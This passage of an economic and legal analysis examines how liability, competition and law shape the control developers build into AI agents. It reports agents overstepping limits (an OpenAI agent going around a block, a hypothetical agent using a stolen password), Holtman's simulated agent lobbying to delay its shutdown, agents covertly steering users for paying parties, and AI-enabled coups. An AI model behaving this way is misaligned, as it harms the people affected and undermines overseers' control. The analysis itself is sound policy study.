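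In an extension, the provider is also liable for accidents. If the law moves some existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety investment changes. Additional liability gives everyone more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the product less profitable, which reduces sales and therefore the benefit of making each sale safer. The added reason to prevent accidents outweighs the effect of lower sales if training can prevent most of the accidents.

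Tsoy's results concern frequent, minor errors and exclude catastrophes. They also assume that firms are identical and that AI is not valuable enough to drive anyone out of the market. The main welfare measure leaves out consumers' uncompensated harm, but another extension includes it. Including this harm can raise or lower the best level of safety, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, which causes more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

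Developers' published research fits the idea that companies invest in safety when it improves the product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes models more helpful to customers. None was mainly about controlling AI systems that might not share their developer's aims. The companies may have done such work without publishing it, and the 2026 break-ins have given them stronger reasons to do it.

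### When one developer has little competition

A developer without close rivals can keep an unpopular check and lose few customers, but it also has less to gain by being safer than others. Even if it bears all the harm its agent causes, it may choose the wrong level of control, because a single price cannot reflect how much each customer values that control. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, traces the problem to customers who would still buy at a higher price, because the monopolist cannot learn from its price how much they value quality.

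Suppose an agent has only one seller, whose potential customers are 60 dental practices that would each pay up to $100 a month and 40 hospitals that would each pay up to $150. The seller earns the most, $10,000 a month, by charging everyone $100. A detailed activity log would cost $20 per customer to provide, and is worth $10 to each practice and $50 to each hospital. Its total value of $2,600 would exceed its total cost of $2,000, so society would be better off with it.

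The monopolist would not provide the log. It could raise the price only to $110 without losing the practices, which would leave it $9,000 after the cost of the log. Selling only to hospitals, at $200, would leave it $7,200.

The error can also go the other way. If the log is worth $30 to a practice and nothing to a hospital that has its own, the monopolist can charge everyone $130 and keep $11,000. It therefore adds the log, even though the log's total value to customers is only $1,800. The monopolist's choice depends on how much the log is worth to the customers closest to leaving, while the log's value to society depends on how much it is worth to the average customer.

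The monopolist could avoid this problem by selling the log as an option. But choosing the range of versions creates other distortions, according to *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988). Separate versions would not help people like Ms Lopez either, because they do not buy any version.

Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on three model families, so the developers of those models may have some of this power. Developers who build products on these models have many more rivals.

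### What developers wrote and did in 2025 and 2026

In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the race model, this would reduce the number of competing teams by one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection.

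OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In a later document on its legal obligations, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

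The reasoning behind this clause fits deliberate misuse, because safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. It fits an agent's own mistakes poorly, because a break-in by a rival's agent does not reduce the damage from a break-in by OpenAI's agent. The framework covers both kinds of danger, and the clause does not distinguish between them. The clause's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly OpenAI applies the condition about overall risk.

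The clause might even discourage rivals from loosening their own safeguards. In the payoff table, a developer that drops its check earns 13 only while the other keeps its own. If the other soon follows, each earns 8, less than the 10 it started with. But a rival will be deterred only if it expects OpenAI to follow, and the clause says just that OpenAI could.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, which does not fit a simple race between developers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. It slowed the release even though Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*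 (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI may have been protecting itself as much as the public. It had just suffered an embarrassing incident, and both it and Anthropic were preparing for IPOs. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. The slowdown was also limited. By early September, OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly soon, though at first only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities.

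A developer that refuses a customer on safety grounds can also lose the business without preventing the harm, if a rival will supply what it refuses to. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that OpenAI announced hours later a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not about correctability.

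Developers describe this pressure themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that without global coordination, companies would have to make hard safety decisions "while under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*). A researcher leaving Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

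In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which their models become more capable. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" across the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes both. Developers caught in a prisoner's dilemma would likely ask for limits that bind everyone, but a leading company might also want them because they would make it harder for others to catch up.

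Pachocki's essay also disclosed figures on OpenAI's progress in training models. In the race model, such disclosures could be dangerous, because a leader that learns how close its rivals are may cut corners. Information about safeguards can instead build the trust that Askell and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation. Disclosing progress is therefore more likely to help if developers also show one another that they are keeping to agreed limits.

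On November 24, 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen people in reporting that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety, and some wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These are anonymous accounts of fears, so they cannot show what executives will decide.

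OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might delay releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to strengthen security. Such delays may have other causes too, but they suggest that commercial pressure does not fully determine what developers do.

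Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would remove the pressure from impatient customers, but a developer that uses its best model for its own research can still get ahead by interrupting it less often.

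## When developers build in more control than society would choose

Weak liability and impatient customers push developers towards too little control, but other pressures can lead a developer to build in more control than society would choose, or to keep control that would do more good if someone else held it. The developer may have to pay for its agent's mistakes while other people enjoy most of the agent's benefits. It may lose more from a scandal than the victims did. It may also make money from the control itself.

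### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Imagine that the dental practice's debt-collection agent can correct wrong bills without asking anyone. Each correction is worth $10, mostly to patients, who pay nothing for the agent. The developer can collect only $3 of that through its subscription fee. One correction in 100 goes wrong and costs someone $500, so the expected harm per correction is $5. Society gains $5 on average from each correction, but a developer that pays for all the harm loses $2. The developer will therefore make the agent ask first, and wrong bills will go uncorrected if nobody at the practice has time to answer.

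More generally, let *b* be the benefit of letting the agent act and *h* the expected harm. Let *s* be the developer's share of the benefit and *l* its share of the harm. Society gains if *b* is greater than *h*, but the developer gains only if *sb* is greater than *lh*. If *s* is 0.3 and *l* is 1, the developer blocks any action whose benefit is less than about 3.3 times the harm.

The result reverses when *l* is smaller than *s*. If the developer bore 20% of the harm, it would allow actions that did up to 1.5 times as much harm as good. Uncaptured benefits are therefore most likely to cause excessive control where victims can easily prove their claims, as large business customers with contracts often can. They are less likely to do so for false credit reports, because most victims never find out what happened. Nobody has measured either share for a real agent.

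Legal scholars have noticed the same imbalance elsewhere. Gilead and Green (2017), in *Positive Externalities and the Economics of Proximate Cause*, argue that limiting the scope of liability can make up for benefits that the injurer could not capture. Porat (2009), in *Private Production of Public Goods*, proposes that people who confer unrequested benefits should sometimes be able to recover part of the value of those benefits.

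### When a scandal costs more than the harm

A stop button limits the damage an agent can do. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, expects owners to welcome the button because it reduces their exposure to liability and bad publicity. But fear of bad publicity can also lead developers to build in more control than society would choose.

Suppose a failure does $1 million of harm, which the developer pays for in full. Customers then leave, and the developer loses another $10 million in profit, $9 million of which goes to rivals with equally good agents. The developer has lost $11 million, but society has lost only $2 million. If extra approval prompts could prevent the failure at a cost of $5 million, the developer would add them, and society would be $3 million worse off.

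If only one such failure in ten became public, the developer's expected loss would fall to $2 million, and the developer would leave out the prompts, as society would want. An agent might therefore ask for confirmation twice before posting on a company's social media account, where a mistake would be embarrassing, but not ask at all before writing to a credit bureau.

The Hugging Face break-in hurt OpenAI, but public condemnation doesn't always do lasting damage. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk in March 2026, and the company's valuation has since reportedly passed $900 billion, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The cases differ because the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for a refusal rather than a failure, and some customers may have admired it for refusing.

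### Control that earns money

The connection that lets a developer repair an agent also lets the developer influence what the agent does for its customers. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work only for the user.

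For example, a user asks an agent for the best cheap printer, and the agent favours a manufacturer that pays its developer. She can stop the agent at any time, but she has no reason to because she can't see the harm happening. Her stop button therefore gives her almost no effective correctability against it. Stocker and Lehr call her position an illusion of exclusive control.

Stocker and Lehr give two reasons to expect more of this steering. Advertisers now pay for human attention, and if agents do people's browsing, some of that money may go to the companies that build the agents. Users also come to depend on an agent that serves them well and remembers their preferences, which makes it harder to leave. People with technical skills can customise their own systems, while everyone else mostly takes what the developer offers. Stocker and Lehr describe incentives and risks but don't measure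 how often developers steer agents this way.

The power to revoke access can be profitable too. Suppose a dental practice would have to spend $6,000 reorganising its records around an agent that would then save it $10,000. Once the practice has spent the money, a developer that can revoke its access could demand half of the savings to keep the agent running. The practice would be left with $5,000, less than it spent. If the practice expects this, it won't reorganise its records, and society loses a net gain of $4,000. Economists call this hold-up. A developer can avoid it by committing to a price in advance, though a contract can't easily cover every future change to the agent.

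### Platform control and user control

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyse hold-up by a different gatekeeper, the website or app on which an agent works. A shopper might want another company's agent to compare products and place orders through her Amazon account. Under what they call platform control, Amazon can refuse any automated agent. Under user control, she can have an agent do anything her account already lets her do by hand.

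In their model, the user, the agent's developer and the platform each invest first and then bargain over the gains. The user sets up her tasks, the developer adapts its agent to the site, and the platform maintains its systems. Each then receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join together. For the developer this is

[2(*V* − *K*) + *v*(UA) + *v*(AP) − 2*v*(UP)]/6

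*V* is the value that the user (U), the agent's developer (A) and the platform (P) create by cooperating, and *K* is the expected cost of privacy leaks, fraud and other harm. The remaining terms are what each pair could achieve without the third party.

Only *v*(UA) differs between the two regimes. It is zero under platform control, because the platform can block the agent, and positive under user control. If it were 12 under user control, the user and the developer would each receive 2 more than under platform control, and the platform would receive 4 less. The user and the developer therefore have more reason to invest under user control.

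A safety externality remains when users have control, because user control does not increase the developer's share of the harm. *K* has a weight of one third in the developer's payoff under both regimes, so an improvement that cuts expected harm by $9 is worth only $3 to the developer. The developer would refuse to spend $4 on that improvement, although society would gain a net $5.

Zhang and Xu propose a third regime, certified delegation, under which a platform would have to admit agents that met a published risk standard but could refuse others. The standard would cover matters such as clear authorisation, activity logs and the user's ability to withdraw permission.

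| Regime | Welfare | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10.90 | – |
| Platform control | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe any real platform. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to platform control because the model leaves out the main safety argument for a platform's veto, that a platform can keep dangerous agents out altogether. In the formula, risk depends only on how much the agent's developer invests, and user control increases that investment, so the risk is slightly lower under user control.

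Lower risk accounts for only about 2% of certification's advantage over user control. Almost all the rest comes from making the developer invest more, because the model uses a single number for investment in both capability and safety. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. The welfare figure for certification also leaves out the cost of running the scheme.

They do not claim that one regime is best everywhere. A shopping agent mainly saves its user time, whereas an agent inside a messaging account reads messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to that. The case for letting the platform refuse the agent is therefore stronger for messaging.

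A developer that can revoke a customer's access is in much the same position as the platform. It may use that power to stop a dangerous agent or to extract a higher fee, and the customer may not be able to tell which.

### Obedience to the wrong party

An agent that its developer can fully correct will also serve a developer who misuses it. Holtman's main example shows why making an agent correctable doesn't settle who should correct it. An agent runs a car factory and scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people decide that petrol car production should stop, they press a button, after which each petrol car scores −2. In the simulations, an agent without a safety layer often gave up a tenth of its production to lobby for a delay in pressing the button.

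Holtman's safety layer makes the agent indifferent to how long people take to decide whether to press the stop button. The owner may still care a great deal, because harmful behaviour can be profitable. Holtman therefore asks who should be allowed to press the button, and suggests that emergency services might one day need to do so without consulting the owner, even though owners would object.

The safety layer also has a drawback. An agent that is indifferent to when the button is pressed won't prepare for the conditions that follow, even if it can predict them. For example, the factory might have to switch to electric cars without having invested in the change.

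Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that obeyed a few leaders could make that cooperation unnecessary. The paper also discusses systems with secret loyalties and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Its proposed remedies include rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful models.

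One response is to make agents less obedient, but an agent that judges for itself whom to obey may judge badly, and its developer would then struggle to repair it. Developers can reduce both this danger and the danger of misuse by restricting some kinds of correction more than others. Pausing an agent does little to help a would-be tyrant, so many people could safely have that power, as long as a pause doesn't cause serious damage. Retraining an agent or giving it new goals is far more useful to someone planning to misuse it, so these changes could require the agreement of several people who don't answer to the same boss.

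### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. The models would never resist correction or shutdown and would have to communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model would have to fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it.

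Whether this is too much control depends on what the rules block. Suppose 1,000 tasks a month run into a rule. Working around the rule would be harmless and save the user $20 in 900 of them, but would hurt someone in the other 100. If all 1,000 tasks fail, users lose $18,000, so the rule is worthwhile only if each harmful workaround would do more than $180 of damage on average. The threshold is lower if users can finish some of the failed tasks another way.

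The Medicare breach shows the value of such a rule. OpenAI's agent went around a block, whereas a model following Microsoft's draft would have stopped. But if an agent is renaming files and the block is a badly written rule, stopping and failing the task may achieve nothing.

Microsoft accepts that it may give up some generality, autonomy or capability, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). InfoCom also describes planned tests, including one in which a model told to stop transferring files must stop without reversing the finished steps on its own initiative. This lets a person decide what to do next, but leaves the transfer half-finished.

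In another test, the model must refuse to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. There are good reasons to leave such decisions to the person who has to live with them, but Microsoft also has a private reason to prefer refusal. If an agent chose a user's health insurance well, the user would get nearly all the benefit, while a bad choice could bring Microsoft a lawsuit or bad publicity. Some users who are refused may be too ill or busy to choose well themselves.

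The code also ranks the instructions a model receives. Digital Trends reports that Microsoft's absolute constraints come first, on matters such as weapons capable of mass harm, child safety and large-scale manipulation. The deployer's policies come next and the user's preferences last. A user with a very obedient agent could therefore still be unable to override a deployer's policy that worked against her, unless the policy broke a constraint. People like Ms Lopez have no place in the ranking, and a false credit report is far less serious than the harms given as examples for the constraints.

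Fear of a scandal may have influenced Microsoft, but the Hugging Face break-in can't have prompted the project. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the break-in "a warning shot", but Reuters reports that the company had been working on the draft for five to six months, so work began before July.

The draft is still only a statement of intent. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not used it in training, had asked for six weeks of public comment, and planned to guide its models with a revised version from 2027. The sample tests are artificial conversations generated by one of Microsoft's own models, so they are weak evidence of how often a working agent would fail useful tasks.

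### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute led to lawsuits, in which the central issue was how much power a developer keeps over a model after supplying it.

In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The label is meant for suppliers whose products might be used to sabotage or manipulate government systems. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department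 of War*.

The Pentagon held that no private company should have a veto over lawful military operations. An internal memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during one. In a brief supporting the government, the America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a danger even if the supplier does not intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

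Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic won the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), on August 27, when a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The evidence also undercut the fear of remote sabotage. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use there. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

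The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, deciding two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority focused on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, noting that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

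The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The courts also emphasised different layers of control. The California judge found that Anthropic had no remote control over the Pentagon's models, but the Washington majority found that the trained disposition could be a risk even without remote control.

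The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review adds that the ruling might apply to ordinary software companies that can send updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive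 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the government.

Neither ruling settles whether Anthropic kept more control than was good for society. The restrictions reduced the Pentagon's control over a tool it was paying for. They also protected people the Pentagon might have surveilled, who had no say in the contract. Someone who trusts elected governments to police themselves will probably think Anthropic kept too much control, while someone who worries about a few officials controlling obedient AI will see the restrictions as a useful check.

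The case gives some evidence of how much developers value remote control. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can sometimes intervene while a customer is using Claude. In the government version, the monitoring can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see its results. Anthropic gave up this control for a customer with a contract worth up to $200 million, and a small business such as a dental practice probably couldn't negotiate the same terms.

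If the Washington ruling stands, developers that sell to the US government will have a new reason to give up remote control. Doing so would limit their power over customers but also make it harder to repair a faulty agent quickly.

### Too much and too little at once

A developer can keep too much control for itself while giving too little to users and outsiders. The table gives invented figures, in dollars per customer per month, for two features that the developer of the debt-collection agent might add. The developer bears the full cost of both.

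| Feature | Harm prevented | Part of that harm the developer would have borne | Cost | Extra income for the developer | Developer's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote power to revoke and steer the agent | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| A way for people to dispute a report before it reaches a credit bureau | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The extra income in the first row comes from locked-in customers, so it is not a gain to society. The developer adds the remote control and leaves out the dispute process. Both decisions are wrong, and together they leave society $7 worse off than it could be. A law that simply demanded more control might make this worse, because the developer could comply by adding more remote control.

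Defenders of strict control can fairly reply that too much control is easier to undo than too little. Anthropic took only a few months in 2026 to replace manual approval as the default in Claude Code. The harm from too little control can be permanent, because nobody can reverse a death or recall a model's weights once other people have copied them.

Suppose strict control costs society $2 million a year, and it takes two years to learn whether it is necessary. Starting strict and relaxing later then costs $4 million. If starting loose carries a 10% chance of a permanent $100 million loss that strict control would prevent, its expected cost is $10 million, so starting strict is better. It remains better as long as the chance of that loss is above 4%.

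But strict control can also cause permanent losses. If there were also a 7% chance that whoever held the control would misuse it and do $100 million of damage, starting with strict control would cost $11 million on average, and starting with loose control would be better. Those who profit from control may also be reluctant to give it up. A developer has little reason to release customers who can't easily leave, and leaders who had used obedient AI to seize power would not hand it back. The reply is therefore much stronger for a stop button that many people can use than for a developer's exclusive power to redirect agents.

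## Who pays under current law, and what that leads developers to build

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so anyone an agent harms has to rely on older law. How much the developer has to pay for the harm depends on which law applies, and this affects how much control over the agent the developer builds in and who can use that control.

Suppose the dental practice's receptionist tells its agent only to clear the overdue accounts. While looking for the address of a Maria Lopez who owes $400, the agent finds an old password in an email, logs in to a neighbouring clinic's records, copies the details of a different Maria Lopez and reports her to a credit bureau. Her mortgage costs her an extra $8,000, and the clinic spends $12,000 investigating the intrusion.

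The practice can't avoid liability by blaming the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong answer it gave. The practice is therefore the obvious party to sue, and the developer is harder to hold liable.

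### Negligence and product liability

To win a negligence claim against the developer, Ms Lopez would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. Courts can judge care with the Learned Hand test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If checking a debtor's date of birth costs $2 per report and prevents $5 of harm on average, a developer that omits the check is negligent. If the check costs $6, the developer can omit it and owe nothing, and the victims bear the loss.

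Victims may struggle even to reach that comparison. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that an error may come from careless development or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system, and that outsiders can rarely tell which. Even a carefully built agent might have made the same mistake. Medical malpractice law sometimes handles this uncertainty by awarding damages for a lost chance. Under that approach, if better design would have prevented 40% of such errors, Ms Lopez would receive 40% of $8,000, or $3,200. Herbosch suggests that courts could extend this approach to AI.

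Her purely financial loss is a further obstacle. In negligence and product liability cases, American courts generally don't award damages for such losses to a stranger who has suffered no injury or property damage. The rule has exceptions, but a more expensive mortgage is typical of the losses it excludes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes the practice hard to sue too. Ms Lopez generally has to dispute the entry with the credit bureau first, and can sue under the Act only if the practice then fails to investigate properly. If the agent had instead deleted a patient's allergy record and the patient had been injured, the rule on financial loss would not bar the patient's claim.

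In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. But product liability applies without fault mainly to manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the intended design. Herbosch expects courts to treat most harmful AI output as a design defect, because it results from training. The victim must then show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer, which involves much the same comparison of costs and benefits as negligence.

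Developers also have a duty to warn users about risks. A warning may help the receptionist, but Ms Lopez will never see it.

Both kinds of claim probably give developers a reason to prefer visible controls. A lawyer can point to a missing confirmation screen and say what adding one would have cost. A flaw in an agent's trained disposition is harder for an outsider to find, and proving that different training would have fixed it is harder still. A developer worried about lawsuits may therefore add a screen even where better training would prevent more harm.

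### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

The neighbouring clinic might do better under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The clinic's $12,000 loss meets that threshold, but neither the practice nor the developer knew that the agent was using someone else's password. As Dickinson Wright notes, hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company in that position.

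Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-misuse and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly on the theory that the company misled people about its products' safety. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

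When liability requires intent, developers have another reason not to monitor their agents. If a developer's staff see an agent using a stolen password and let it continue, the developer is closer to having intended the access than one that never monitored the agent.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would weaken that incentive. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. After the break-ins of 2026, few developers of capable agents could plausibly say they had no reason to know.

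The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley's article previewing the bill instead described companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly. The difference matters because courts know how to judge whether a company was reckless but have no settled way to judge whether a program was. The bill is not law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

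### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Dickinson Wright says that one of the biggest builders of AI agents, which it doesn't name, makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The company is almost certainly Meta, whose new Commercial Terms took effect on October 30, 2026. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports the same wording.

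Meta's terms apply to businesses that run advertisements, Facebook pages or WhatsApp Business accounts. Businesses accept the terms by continuing to use the services and can opt out only of arbitration, according to the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Agencies told Rijo's publication that Meta's advertising tools had added links, translations and AI-generated images without their consent. A customer can therefore be responsible for changes it had no chance to approve.

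Meta's customers reportedly must also cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone brings a claim over the Business Agents they use. Under30CEO's *AI Liability* relies on other outlets' reports for this and advises readers to check the contract itself.

Other developers shift responsibility too. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions" that its services take on their behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT Business Hub terms originally seemed to make businesses give up a wide range of claims against the company. OpenAI revised the terms on November 18, hours after a reporter asked about them, and businesses now give up only claims connected with their own agents, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

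These contracts can't take away Ms Lopez's right to sue, because she never agreed to them. But if she sues the developer and wins, the developer can claim the damages back from the practice if the practice has promised to cover its losses.

That doesn't necessarily weaken the developer's incentives. If the practice expects to pay $5 a month for such claims, it will pay $5 less for the agent, and the developer can profit by adding a check that costs $3 a month and prevents them. But if the practice underestimates the claims at $1 a month, it will pay only $1 more for an agent with the check, and the developer will leave it out. A small business that accepts new terms without reading them is more likely to underestimate the risk. It may also be unable to pay a large claim, in which case the promise is worth little to the developer.

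### What California changed and what Congress has proposed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the example, neither the developer nor the practice could escape liability by arguing that the agent acted autonomously when it used the password.

The statute doesn't create a new right to sue or make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. For example, the developer might say that the practice should never have given the agent access to old emails. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that AB 316 leaves open how courts should divide responsibility between users and developers.

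The AI LEAD Act would change more. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and two more senators joined them in March 2026. It was still in the Judiciary Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and PolicyRisk listed no recorded votes on it in August.

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove one of Ms Lopez's main obstacles. She would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That would help someone who learns about a false report only when a lender turns her down.

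She would still have to prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, because the bill makes developers strictly liable only for such products. To show that the design was defective, she would usually have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, though a court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred.

The practice would be liable in the same way as the developer if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count as a substantial modification, so the practice could add its own approval step without taking on the developer's liability. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the practice might have to pay instead. That would give deployers a reason to avoid developers that couldn't pay for their mistakes.

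The bill would also ban contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability. It doesn't mention customers' promises to cover a developer's losses, so courts would have to decide whether the ban applies to such promises.

Other proposals would change the law in different ways. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). His earlier draft placed duties on agent providers that no contract could waive, including a duty to keep records that users can review in real time (FindKnowDo, *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*). In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate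 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, that bill could displace AB 316.

### How liability favours some designs over others

Who pays can also change what companies build. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue this about self-driving cars in *Grounding the case for a European approach*. They compare two designs that could both drive anywhere a person could. One lets the user switch self-driving on and off, and the other has no human controls.

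If the owner has to pay for every accident, even when the car is driving itself, she will want to decide when to trust it. Insurers may offer her different terms depending on how safe the car is and how she drives. Bertolini and Riccaboni expect this rule to favour cars that let a human take over.

A manufacturer that has to pay for every accident, including those the user causes, will want to keep people from controlling the car unless safety strictly requires it. Bertolini and Riccaboni expect this rule to favour cars without human controls and to bring self-driving cars into use sooner.

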